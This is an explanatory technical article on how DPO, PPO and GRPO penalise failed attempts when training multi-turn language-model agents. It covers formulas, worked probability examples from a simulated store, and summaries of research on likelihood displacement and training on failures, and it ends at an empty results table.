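# DPO, PPO and GRPO on multi-turn agent tasks: how each penalises failed attempts, and where single-turn results do not carry over

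## Agent tasks and the three training methods

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) are methods for training a language model further once it has learned to predict text. All three aim to make good outputs more probable and bad outputs less so. OpenAI researchers introduced PPO, the oldest, in 2017 and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. DPO followed in 2023 as a simpler way to fit a model to preferences between pairs of answers, and GRPO in 2024 as a variant of PPO for mathematics problems that needs less computing power. Researchers first applied DPO and GRPO to tasks that require a single output, such as a summary, a chat reply or a worked solution. They have since used all three methods to train agents, which are models that act in an environment over many steps. Most attempts at agent tasks mix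 good and bad steps, so it matters a great deal how a method decides what to make less probable.

### A shopping task from search to purchase

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), based on the text so far. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output is called a *policy*, usually written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights.

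One of the most common places to test such a policy is a simulated online store. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built it from 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written shopping instructions. On the search page the agent types a query; on every other page it clicks a button. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, print a complete purchase by Qwen2.5, a small open model. The instruction asks for a machine-washable women's hoodie or sweatshirt in "vintage camo", size large, for under 60 dollars. The attempt goes like this:

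1. The model searches for "holiday hoodie vintage camo large dry clean", and the store returns a page of results.
2. It clicks on a unisex hoodie priced between 36.99 and 48.99 dollars.
3. It selects the size.
4. It selects the colour.
5. It clicks the "buy now" button.

Each of these steps is a *turn*: one output of the model and one reply from the environment. The whole sequence is a *trajectory*, or a *rollout* when it comes from sampling the model. The first four turns earn a reward of 0 and the last earns 0.8. This is an *outcome reward*, a single score at the end. The model included size and colour in the search query, against the instructions in the prompt, but the reward does not identify this mistake.

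WebShop computes the score from the product that the agent buys:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \times \frac{m_{\text{att}} + m_{\text{opt}} + p}{n_{\text{att}} + n_{\text{opt}} + 1}$$

$n$ is the number of features the instruction requires, and $m$ is the number of those features the product has. The subscripts separate attributes (such as "waterproof") from options (such as size). The term $p$ is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ lowers the score when the product is the wrong kind of thing. If an instruction includes two attributes and two options, the denominator is five, and a purchase that misses one attribute scores 0.8. Only a score of exactly 1 counts as a success, so the hoodie purchase is a failure even though it earned most of the reward.

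The simplest way to train an agent on such a task is *supervised fine-tuning*, which adjusts the weights to make demonstrated outputs more probable. Yao and colleagues recorded more than 1,600 human shopping sessions for this purpose. The demonstrations can also come from the model itself. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) ran a model ten times on each of several thousand programming tasks and kept the 6,548 trajectories whose code passed the tests. They then trained only on those trajectories, skipping any turn with a badly formatted command. This method, called *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, discards the failed attempts, while DPO, PPO and GRPO all try to learn from them.

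### DPO: pairs of outputs

DPO learns from comparisons. Each training example has a prompt $x$, a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$. The loss that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive, and that training makes as small as possible, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \log \sigma \big( \beta\, [\, h(y_w) - h(y_l) \,] \big) \Big], \qquad h(y) = \log \big( \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big)$$

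The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, normally taken just before DPO training, so the log-ratio $h(y)$ measures how much more or less probable an output has become since that copy was made. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how tightly training holds the model to the reference policy. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios and shrinks as that gap grows, so it does not fully determine the two probabilities.

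The formula looks arbitrary until one sees where it comes from. Suppose we want the policy that earns the highest average reward without straying far from the reference policy, with distance measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each output by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, this gives the reward in terms of the policy:

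$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ would take far too much compute to calculate. But under the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, the probability that a judge prefers one output to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. Both rewards contain the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels. The cancellation works only because both outputs answer the same prompt.

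At each update, DPO makes the preferred output more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a weight that is largest when the model ranks the rejected output above the preferred one. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weight could cause the model's text to degenerate.

The only data DPO needs is a fixed collection of pairs. The standard recipe samples both outputs from the reference policy and asks people which is better. For the shopping task, one could run the model twice on the same instruction and label the higher-scoring attempt as preferred. Training then no longer needs the store because it is *offline*, meaning it never samples from the model again.

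### PPO: a critic and a limit on each update

PPO works *on-policy*, on fresh attempts by the current model. It alternates between collecting trajectories and updating the weights on them. The objective in Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, which training makes as large as possible, is

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t \left[ \min\left( \rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t \right) \right], \qquad \rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t | s_t) \,/\, \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t | s_t)$$

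The state $s_t$ is the text the language model has in front of it at step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action it took there. The *importance ratio* $\rho_t$ is the action's probability under the current model divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version of the model that collected the data. The *advantage* $\hat{A}_t$ estimates how much better the action was than the model's average action in that state. Training raises the probability of an action if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

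The rest of the formula is *clipping*, which limits how far an update pushes a token's probability in the intended direction but still allows corrections. The function $\text{clip}$ keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. For example, a token might have probability 0.50 when the model produces it and then receive a negative advantage. Once its probability has fallen to 0.40, the ratio is 0.8, the objective goes flat, and the token contributes no further push until the next round of data collection. If updates on other tokens have instead raised its probability to 0.65, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the downward push continues in full.

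The advantage comes from a second network, the *critic*, which predicts the reward still to come from a given state, $V(s_t)$. A separate squared-error loss trains it. After each action one can check whether things went better or worse than the critic expected:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are both between 0 and 1. The sum on the right is *generalized advantage estimation*, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues developed for simulated walking robots in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). The discount $\gamma$ shrinks rewards that arrive later, and $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the critic. At $\lambda = 0$ the advantage is the one-step surprise $\delta_t$, which varies little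 from sample to sample but is wrong whenever the critic is wrong. At $\lambda = 1$ it is the discounted reward that followed minus the critic's prediction, which is noisier but does not depend on the critic being accurate.

Some invented critic predictions for the hoodie purchase, with $\gamma = 1$ and each turn treated as one action, show the difference:

| Turn | Predicted reward before the turn | Advantage, $\lambda = 0$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 1$ |
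|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.50 | −0.10 | +0.30 |
| Click the hoodie | 0.40 | +0.20 | +0.40 |
| Select size | 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Select colour | 0.70 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Buy (reward 0.8) | 0.75 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

In this made-up case, the clumsy search returned poor results, so the critic's prediction fell from 0.50 to 0.40. With $\lambda = 0$, PPO would make that search less probable even though the purchase went fairly well. With $\lambda = 1$, PPO credits the search with everything that followed. Deciding which steps deserve the reward or the blame is called *credit assignment*, and PPO uses the critic for this.

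PPO needs a source of rewards that it can query throughout training and a critic, which is typically about as large as the policy. Language-model training usually also uses a reference policy. At each token, the trainer subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the reference.

### GRPO: several attempts at the same task

GRPO removes the critic. The reasoning in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) is partly about memory and partly about accuracy: when only the last token of an answer receives a score, it is hard to train a network that predicts the reward correctly at every token before it. GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same question, scores each one, and uses the group's average as the baseline. The advantage of output $i$ with reward $r_i$ is

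$$\hat{A}_i = (r_i - \bar{r}) \,/\, \text{SD}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and SD is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how spread out they are. With outcome rewards, every token of the output receives this same number. The objective keeps PPO's clipping. An output $o_i$ that is $|o_i|$ tokens long contributes

$$J_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|} \sum_{t} \left( C_{i,t} - \beta\, D_{i,t} \right)$$

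and training makes the average of $J_i$ over the group as large as possible. Here $C_{i,t}$ is PPO's clipped term for token $t$, the same minimum as before with $\hat{A}_i$ as the advantage. $D_{i,t}$ is an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets how much it counts. GRPO subtracts it directly from the objective, where PPO for language models usually builds it into the reward.

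Suppose four attempts at the hoodie instruction earn 0.8, 0.8, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.4, so the two purchases get an advantage of +1 and the two failures get −1. All five turns of the purchase above receive +1, including the clumsy search. If all four attempts had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing about the task from the group.

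GRPO needs no critic or preference pairs, but it needs repeated attempts from the same starting point, so the environment must be resettable. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question. Golubev and colleagues started with ten trajectories per problem for the much longer programming tasks. PPO can use a single attempt at each task because its critic provides the baseline.

### From one answer to a trajectory

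Formally, a single-turn task is a decision problem with one step. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, call it "degenerate" because the prompt is the only state, the answer is the only action, and the episode then ends. When an environment responds to the model's actions, several things change that the formulas above do not show.

In agent tasks, the model's context includes text it did not write, such as the list of products in the shopping task or the documents a search agent retrieves. Training the model to predict this text would teach it to imitate the store or the search engine. The usual remedy is a *loss mask*, which *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) writes as a factor of 1 for tokens from the model and 0 for tokens from outside. The model still reads the masked text and uses it in later decisions,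 but is not trained to predict it. *Search-R1* (2025), which trains a model to answer questions with a search engine, compares training with and without the mask and reports that the mask made training more stable and improved results. In DPO, the environment's replies drop out of the formula in any case, because the probability of a given reply to a given action is the same whichever policy acted, and so cancels in each log-ratio.

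In agent tasks, states also depend on earlier actions. Two answers to a mathematics question start from the same text, but after the first different click in two shopping attempts, the model sees different pages, and a sensible action on one page may not exist on the other. This is a particular problem for DPO's derivation, because although both attempts start from the same instruction, the pair then compares actions taken in different situations. If the environment's replies are partly random, the ideal policy in the derivation would also have to shift probability towards lucky replies, which no policy can control.

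In agent tasks, rewards often arrive late. *TSR* (Djuhera, Kadhe et al., 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that searches correctly, opens the right item and picks the right colour, but gets zero reward for the trajectory because it never clicks the "buy" button. If other attempts in the group succeeded, GRPO assigns the three correct steps the same negative advantage as the missed purchase. A well-trained PPO critic could in principle distinguish the correct steps from the mistake, but it has to learn from the same late rewards. DPO, like GRPO, has no mechanism for making this distinction, at least when each pair compares whole trajectories.

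Finally, attempts differ in length by more than single-turn answers usually do. The factor $1/|o_i|$ in GRPO gives each trajectory equal weight, so if one failed attempt is twice as long as another, each of its tokens is penalised half as much. Golubev and colleagues use DAPO, a variant of GRPO that averages over all the tokens in a batch instead, which gives long trajectories more influence in total. Standard DPO sums the log-probabilities of all tokens without dividing by length.

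#### Tokens or turns as actions

PPO and GRPO both leave open what counts as an action. In the *token-level* view, each token is an action and the state is all the text before it. Most software for training language models uses this view because it carries over directly from single answers. Li and colleagues argue that it makes the critic's predictions less accurate, because the critic has to handle two very different changes of state. Within one output, each new state adds a single token, but at the end of a turn the next state adds a page of new text.

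In the *turn-level* view, the model's entire output in a turn is one action, and the state is the full history through the environment's latest reply. The critic makes one prediction per turn, and every token in the turn shares one advantage. The importance ratio is the product of the token ratios, which changes how clipping behaves. If each of 100 tokens becomes 1% more probable, each token ratio is 1.01, well below the clipping limit of 1.2, but their product is about 2.7. If the advantage is positive, clipping would then stop the update on the whole turn.

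The discount also affects turn-level and token-level training differently. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and five turns, the final reward keeps about 96% of its value at the first turn. Over a thousand tokens it would keep less than 0.01%, so the start of the trajectory would receive almost no training signal. Li and colleagues therefore fix both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ at 1 in the token-level version.

The choice matters less for GRPO with outcome rewards, at least for the advantage, because every token and turn in a trajectory gets the same advantage either way.

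### Test environments

A handful of environments recur in experiments on these methods:

- **WebShop** is the simulated store above, with a score between 0 and 1 at purchase.
- **ALFWorld** is a text-only household in which the agent carries out chores, such as cleaning a plate and putting it in the fridge.
- **ScienceWorld** is a text-only laboratory with tasks from school science, such as boiling a liquid or testing whether an object conducts electricity.
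- **Sokoban** is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so that one bad push can make a level unsolvable.
- **AppWorld** is a simulated set of everyday apps, such as email, payments and music, which the agent operates by writing code.
- **Search-based question answering** gives the model a search engine and factual questions, many of which require combining several documents. *R1-Searcher* (2025), for example, uses four sets of such "multi-hop" questions, including HotpotQA and Musique.

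Agent tasks differ in how easily the agent can recover from a mistake. A WebShop agent that opens the wrong product can go back to the results. In the Sokoban example from Djuhera and colleagues, a push to the right looks like progress but jams the box against a wall, after which the agent can no longer solve the puzzle.

### Three things called a penalty

Papers on agent training use the word "penalty" for at least three different things.

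DPO penalises an attempt for scoring lower than the other attempt in its pair, regardless of the size of the difference. An attempt that scored 0.8 is rejected if the other scored 1 and preferred if the other scored 0.

PPO and GRPO penalise an action or trajectory when its advantage is negative, meaning it did worse than the baseline, even if its reward is positive. If the hoodie purchase, which scored 0.8, is grouped with three attempts that each scored 1, the mean is 0.95, and GRPO gives every token of the purchase an advantage of about −1.7. A rejected output in DPO and an output with a negative advantage in PPO or GRPO are both *negative samples*, because training pushes their probability down.

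A penalty can also be an explicit deduction from the reward for unwanted behaviour, such as an invalid action. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trains small models on Sokoban, WebShop and other tasks, deducts 0.1 for a response that breaks the required format. Golubev and colleagues penalise slow attempts. Their deduction grows steadily after a certain number of turns and reaches 1, equal to the reward for solving the task, at the maximum number allowed.

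Whether a reward deduction makes an attempt less probable depends on the training method. If all four attempts in a GRPO group lose 0.1 for bad formatting, the mean also drops by 0.1 and every advantage stays the same. In DPO, a deduction matters only if it changes which attempt in a pair ranks higher. In PPO, the critic learns to predict a deduction that happens every time, and the baseline then includes it.

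## A worked example: what happens to probabilities when a bad sample is pushed down

DPO, PPO and GRPO all lower the probability of a failed output by adjusting the model's weights. Because probabilities must sum to one, the probability that output loses goes to other outputs, though not necessarily to good ones. A few small calculations show where it goes, and single-turn experiments show how closely real models match these calculations.

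### One step against an unlikely option

Suppose a shopping agent clicks on a hoodie with probability 0.6, a sweatshirt with probability 0.3 and a jacket with probability 0.1. The model computes a score $z_i$ for each option, known as a *logit*, and the *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The agent clicks on the jacket and fails. Training then takes one gradient step of size 1 to lower the jacket's log-probability. This step lowers the jacket's logit by $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$ and raises every other logit by that option's probability.

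| Product | Probability before | Change in logit | Before × exp(change) | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoodie | 0.60 | +0.6 | 1.093 | 0.71 |
| Sweatshirt | 0.30 | +0.3 | 0.405 | 0.26 |
| Jacket | 0.10 | −0.9 | 0.041 | 0.03 |

The sweatshirt's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.26, although training did not penalise it. Its logit rose, but the hoodie's rose twice as much, and probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. When a small training step penalises option $k$, another option gains probability only if its current probability is above $\sum_j p_j^2 - p_k$. Here that threshold is $0.46 - 0.10 = 0.36$, which lies between the sweatshirt's probability and the hoodie's.

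*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the "squeezing effect", in which a downward push moves probability from less likely options to more likely ones. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole sequences. If the sweatshirt was the right purchase, the update has penalised a real mistake but also made the right answer less likely. This is a case of *likelihood displacement*, in which good outputs lose probability, or fail to gain it, as a side effect of pushing bad ones down.

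A step against the hoodie instead changes the probabilities to 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. Penalising a likely mistake therefore spreads probability out, while penalising an unlikely one concentrates it.

In on-policy training, the agent samples its own clicks, so it picks the hoodie six times as often as the jacket. If only the sweatshirt is correct and training averages the penalties over many fresh clicks, the logits change by −0.18 for the hoodie, +0.21 for the sweatshirt and −0.03 for the jacket, and the sweatshirt's probability rises to 0.38. Fresh sampling therefore raises the probability of the right answer on average, at least when each option has its own logit. Offline training doesn't guarantee this, because a fixed dataset can include the jacket click in every pass, however rarely the agent would now choose it.

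### How hard GRPO pushes

When rewards are 0 or 1 and a fraction $q$ of the group succeeds, GRPO's advantages have a simple form, which Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, use to compare GRPO with supervised learning:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

An alternative is the *leave-one-out* baseline, which subtracts the average reward of the other attempts and does not divide by the standard deviation. For groups of eight, the two methods give:

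| Successes out of 8 | GRPO, each success | GRPO, each failure | Leave-one-out, each success | Leave-one-out, each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.57 | −0.57 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.14 | −1.00 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

GRPO and leave-one-out both penalise a lone failure on an easy task more than one of many failures on a hard task. The difference is larger under GRPO because it divides by the standard deviation. With eight attempts per group, a failure among seven successes gets 4.6 times the penalty of a failure in a group with two successes under GRPO, and 3.5 times under leave-one-out.

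The large penalty on lone failures is risky when the grader makes mistakes. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) considers groups of eight correct attempts and a grader that wrongly fails each attempt with probability 0.05. In 34% of such groups, at least one correct attempt is penalised. If only one is wrongly failed, its advantage is −2.47. (This differs from −2.65 because the sample standard deviation used here divides by seven, while the table above divides by eight.) If advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, these groups add noise to training but do not bias it.

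Eight attempts are also a small sample for judging how easy a task is. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) examined 128 attempts on each of 50 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed exactly once in eight attempts. On 12 of them the failure rate was below one in eight, so the single failure had received too small a penalty under GRPO's formula. By the same reasoning, the penalty was about right or too large on the other 38.

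The model learns nothing from a group of eight failures under either method. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the probability that all $G$ attempts get the same reward as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the task. With eight attempts, that probability is under 1% for a task the model solves half the time, but 43% for one it solves a tenth of the time.

### Where PPO's clipping stops a penalty

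PPO's clipping, which GRPO shares, also treats successes and failures differently. While a token's term is active, the push on its log-probability is the importance ratio times the advantage. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the pushes are:

| Importance ratio | Push when the advantage is +1 | Push when the advantage is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +0.7 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| 1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 1.1 | +1.1 | −1.1 |
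| 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |

The penalty on a bad token stops once its probability ratio falls below $1-\epsilon$, but it has no upper limit. If updates on other tokens have tripled the bad token's probability, the penalty also triples. By contrast, the push in favour of a good token never exceeds 1.2 times its advantage.

Each new round of data collection resets the ratio to 1, so penalties can accumulate. If a token were penalised in ten successive rounds and its ratio fell to 0.8 in each, it would end up with about 11% of its original probability.

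Clipping has no effect if the trainer makes only one update on each fresh batch. The ratio is then exactly 1 when the trainer computes the gradient, and Schulman and colleagues point out that the clipped and unclipped objectives agree to first order at that ratio, so only the learning rate limits the step. Clipping can matter a great deal when the trainer makes several passes over the same data. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with no clipping or other restraint.

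### DPO: a growing margin between two falling probabilities

DPO has no clip and no advantage. The strength of its push depends on the *margin* $m = h(y_w) - h(y_l)$, which is how much the preferred output has gained on the rejected one, in log-probability, since the start of training. The gradient is

$$\beta\, \sigma(-\beta m)\, \big[\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \,\big]$$

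At the start $m = 0$ and the weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is 0.5. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the preferred output has gained 0.02 nats per token (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so this is a relative gain of about 2%). If both outputs are 50 tokens long, the margin is 1 nat and the weight is still near 0.48. If both are 1,000 tokens long, the margin is 20 nats and the weight is near 0.12. The 50-token pair would need a gain of 0.4 nats per token to reach the same weight. In standard DPO, the weight therefore falls after a much smaller change per token when outputs are long, which matters for agents because their trajectories often are.

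The weight depends only on the margin, which can grow while both probabilities fall. Suppose the log-probability of the preferred 1,000-token output drops by 5 nats and that of the rejected one by 25. The preferred output is now about 150 times less likely, yet the margin is again 20 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.13, so training looks successful.

The three-product example cannot produce this result because each option has its own logit. A DPO step raises the preferred option's logit, lowers the rejected option's by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged, so the preferred option's probability always rises. In a real language model, the logits are linked. The model summarises the text so far in one long list of numbers, the *hidden vector*, and each token's logit is the inner product of this vector with a fixed-length vector for that token. A DPO step moves the hidden vector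 in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

Here is an invented case with two-dimensional vectors, in which the trainer prefers "No" to "Never". The difference between their vectors is (0, 0.5), and one step of size 1 adds this to the hidden vector:

| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
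| Never (rejected) | (1, −0.5) | −0.25 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | +0.50 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

"No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, including the part that distinguishes them from "Yes". The margin between them grows by 0.25 nats, but "Yes" gains the most probability.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in real models in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model replied with a single token to agree or disagree. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and averaged the largest fall in the preferred token's probability over ten runs. With "No" preferred to "Never", the probability of "No" in OLMo-1B fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. With "Yes" preferred to "No", the probability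 of "Yes" in Llama-3-8B fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes". The preferred token lost at least 0.21 in every setting they report. Because each run used one prompt and one-token answers, neither long outputs nor conflicts between training examples can explain the result.

For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues derive a score for how likely a pair is to cause displacement. Let $H^+$ and $H^-$ be the sums of the hidden vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected outputs. The score is

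$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

and is higher when the two outputs are more alike in the model's internal representation. To test it, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests. In many of the pairs both answers were refusals, and the model's refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high scores prevented the fall, and did so better than adding a supervised term that raises the preferred answer directly.

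Displacement also occurs on test data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of both preferred and rejected answers was lower there after DPO. The weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$ shrinks as the margin grows, which weakens the update. However, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, argues that the weight often shrinks too little when the rejected output was already very unlikely, and that the downward push then dominates.

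### Displacement in GRPO

GRPO compares a group of successes with a group of failures, so it might have the same side effect. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested for it in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, using mathematics problems and three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They sampled eight answers to each problem and kept the problem only if some were correct and some were wrong. They made a single GRPO update, measured how much the log-probability of the correct answers had changed, and reset the model before the next problem. They repeated this with all negative advantages set to zero.

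With ordinary GRPO, the correct answers to many problems barely gained probability, and in DeepSeek-1.5B a substantial share of them lost it. The gains were much larger without the penalties, often several times as large. Deng and colleagues call the effect "lazy" likelihood displacement because it includes correct answers that hardly gain probability as well as those that lose it. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) shows that the same mechanism can operate over several tool calls.

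The problems with the smallest gains tended to have failed answers that were nearly right. One problem is to count the odd primes below 30. The failed answer lists the primes correctly, but its list of odd numbers stops at 27, so it misses 29 and gives 8 instead of 9. GRPO also penalises the correct list of primes, which appears in the successful answers too.

When Deng and colleagues removed penalties altogether and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only on successes, it averaged 39.8% over five benchmarks, against 41.1% with GRPO. Their fix keeps the penalties but scores each token of a failed answer by how much penalising it would lower the probability of the correct answers, then reduces the penalty on tokens that score above a threshold. This raised the average by 0.8 to 2.4 points in five combinations of model and training data. The smaller gains could be due to chance. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B,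 one extra question solved on AIME, a 30-question competition, accounts for most of the 0.8 points.

### Training on failures alone

If penalties can harm good answers, it is surprising how much a model can learn from penalties alone. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 MATH problems with eight attempts per problem. One version learned only from correct answers and another only from incorrect ones. They measured *pass@k*, the percentage of problems that the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts:

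| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

On MATH, penalising failures alone gave nearly all of the pass@1 gain without the loss at 256 attempts. The AIME figures for 256 attempts are much less certain, because the gap between 53.3 and 50.0 is one question.

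The softmax calculation helps to explain this. A penalty raises the other options in proportion to their current probability, so the likeliest alternatives gain the most. That works well if the base model is usually close to the right answer, and this one could solve 96.9% of MATH problems given enough attempts. A token with probability 0.99 barely moves when it appears in a failed answer, because its logit falls by only 0.01 times the step size. This protects ordinary grammar and other high-confidence predictions.

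The balance between rewards and penalties also affects diversity. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) shows that, if each answer has its own logit, answers outside the group therefore get no push in either direction. When penalties outweigh rewards, those answers gain probability. Zhu and colleagues tracked *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are. It stayed close to the base model's level when they trained on failures only, dropped quickly when they trained on successes only, and declined more gradually with PPO and GRPO. They then trained on both, giving successes a tenth of their usual weight. This version matched PPO's 76.6% with one attempt and scored 96.7% with 256 attempts.

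The result does not hold for every model. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three base models, with DAPO as the method that uses both kinds of sample:

- **Qwen2.5-7B-Math**, the model family that Zhu and colleagues had used, improved with either kind of sample alone, but its training reward rose more with both. Failures alone matched DAPO at 32 attempts.
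- **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B**, which had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, got worse with either kind alone.
- **Qwen3-8B-Base** made no steady progress on failures alone and eventually produced garbled text. On successes alone it learned to guess answers without working them out.

The garbled text shows the limit of relying on the model's existing probabilities. Repeated penalties keep moving probability away from the likely tokens, and without successful attempts to move it back, some of it ends up on irrelevant tokens.

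Tang and colleagues confirmed the effect on entropy. They also found that training on failures made answers longer and training on successes made them shorter. Penalising high-probability tokens in failed answers more heavily raised entropy, and penalising low-probability tokens more heavily reduced it, as in the hoodie and jacket calculations. The best balance they found on Qwen2.5-7B-Math gave successes half the weight of failures. They did not test any of this on agents.

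There is one setting where ignoring successes has a separate justification. A program that fails a unit test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a few public tests may still be wrong. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, found that about 20% of the passing solutions on one programming benchmark, CodeContests, were in fact incorrect. Their method penalises only the failures, and it weakens each penalty as the output becomes less likely than it was under the reference policy. Qwen3-4B gave these results on CodeContests:

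| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| Failures only (Xu and colleagues) | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

The failures-only method is far better than GRPO if the model gets many attempts, but far worse if it gets only one. An agent that has to buy the right product the first time gets one attempt, so the first column applies to it.

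### When every attempt fails

Hard tasks produce many groups with no successes, and GRPO learns nothing from those groups. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that the share of problems with no successes had a correlation of −0.86 with model performance across training checkpoints. This correlation is not strong evidence that the lost signal causes the poor performance, because a weaker model also fails more often. DAPO replaces the groups with no successes with new ones. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes another method, RL-ZVP, which builds advantages from the model's uncertainty at each token.

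*NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead adds one imaginary attempt with the maximum reward to every group before calculating the mean and standard deviation. In a group of eight failures, each failure then gets an advantage of −0.35 instead of 0. In a group with one real success and seven failures, the success drops from +2.65 to +1.87 and each failure goes from −0.38 to −0.53. Since the real advantages now always sum to less than zero, Nan and colleagues also tighten the clip for failures, so that the downward push stops at a probability ratio of 0.84, and loosen it for successes, to 1.24. They had seen training collapse with a fixed penalty of −1 for every failure and a reward of 0.1 for every success.

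They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and summarised pass@k from 1 to 256 attempts in a single score:

| Version | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
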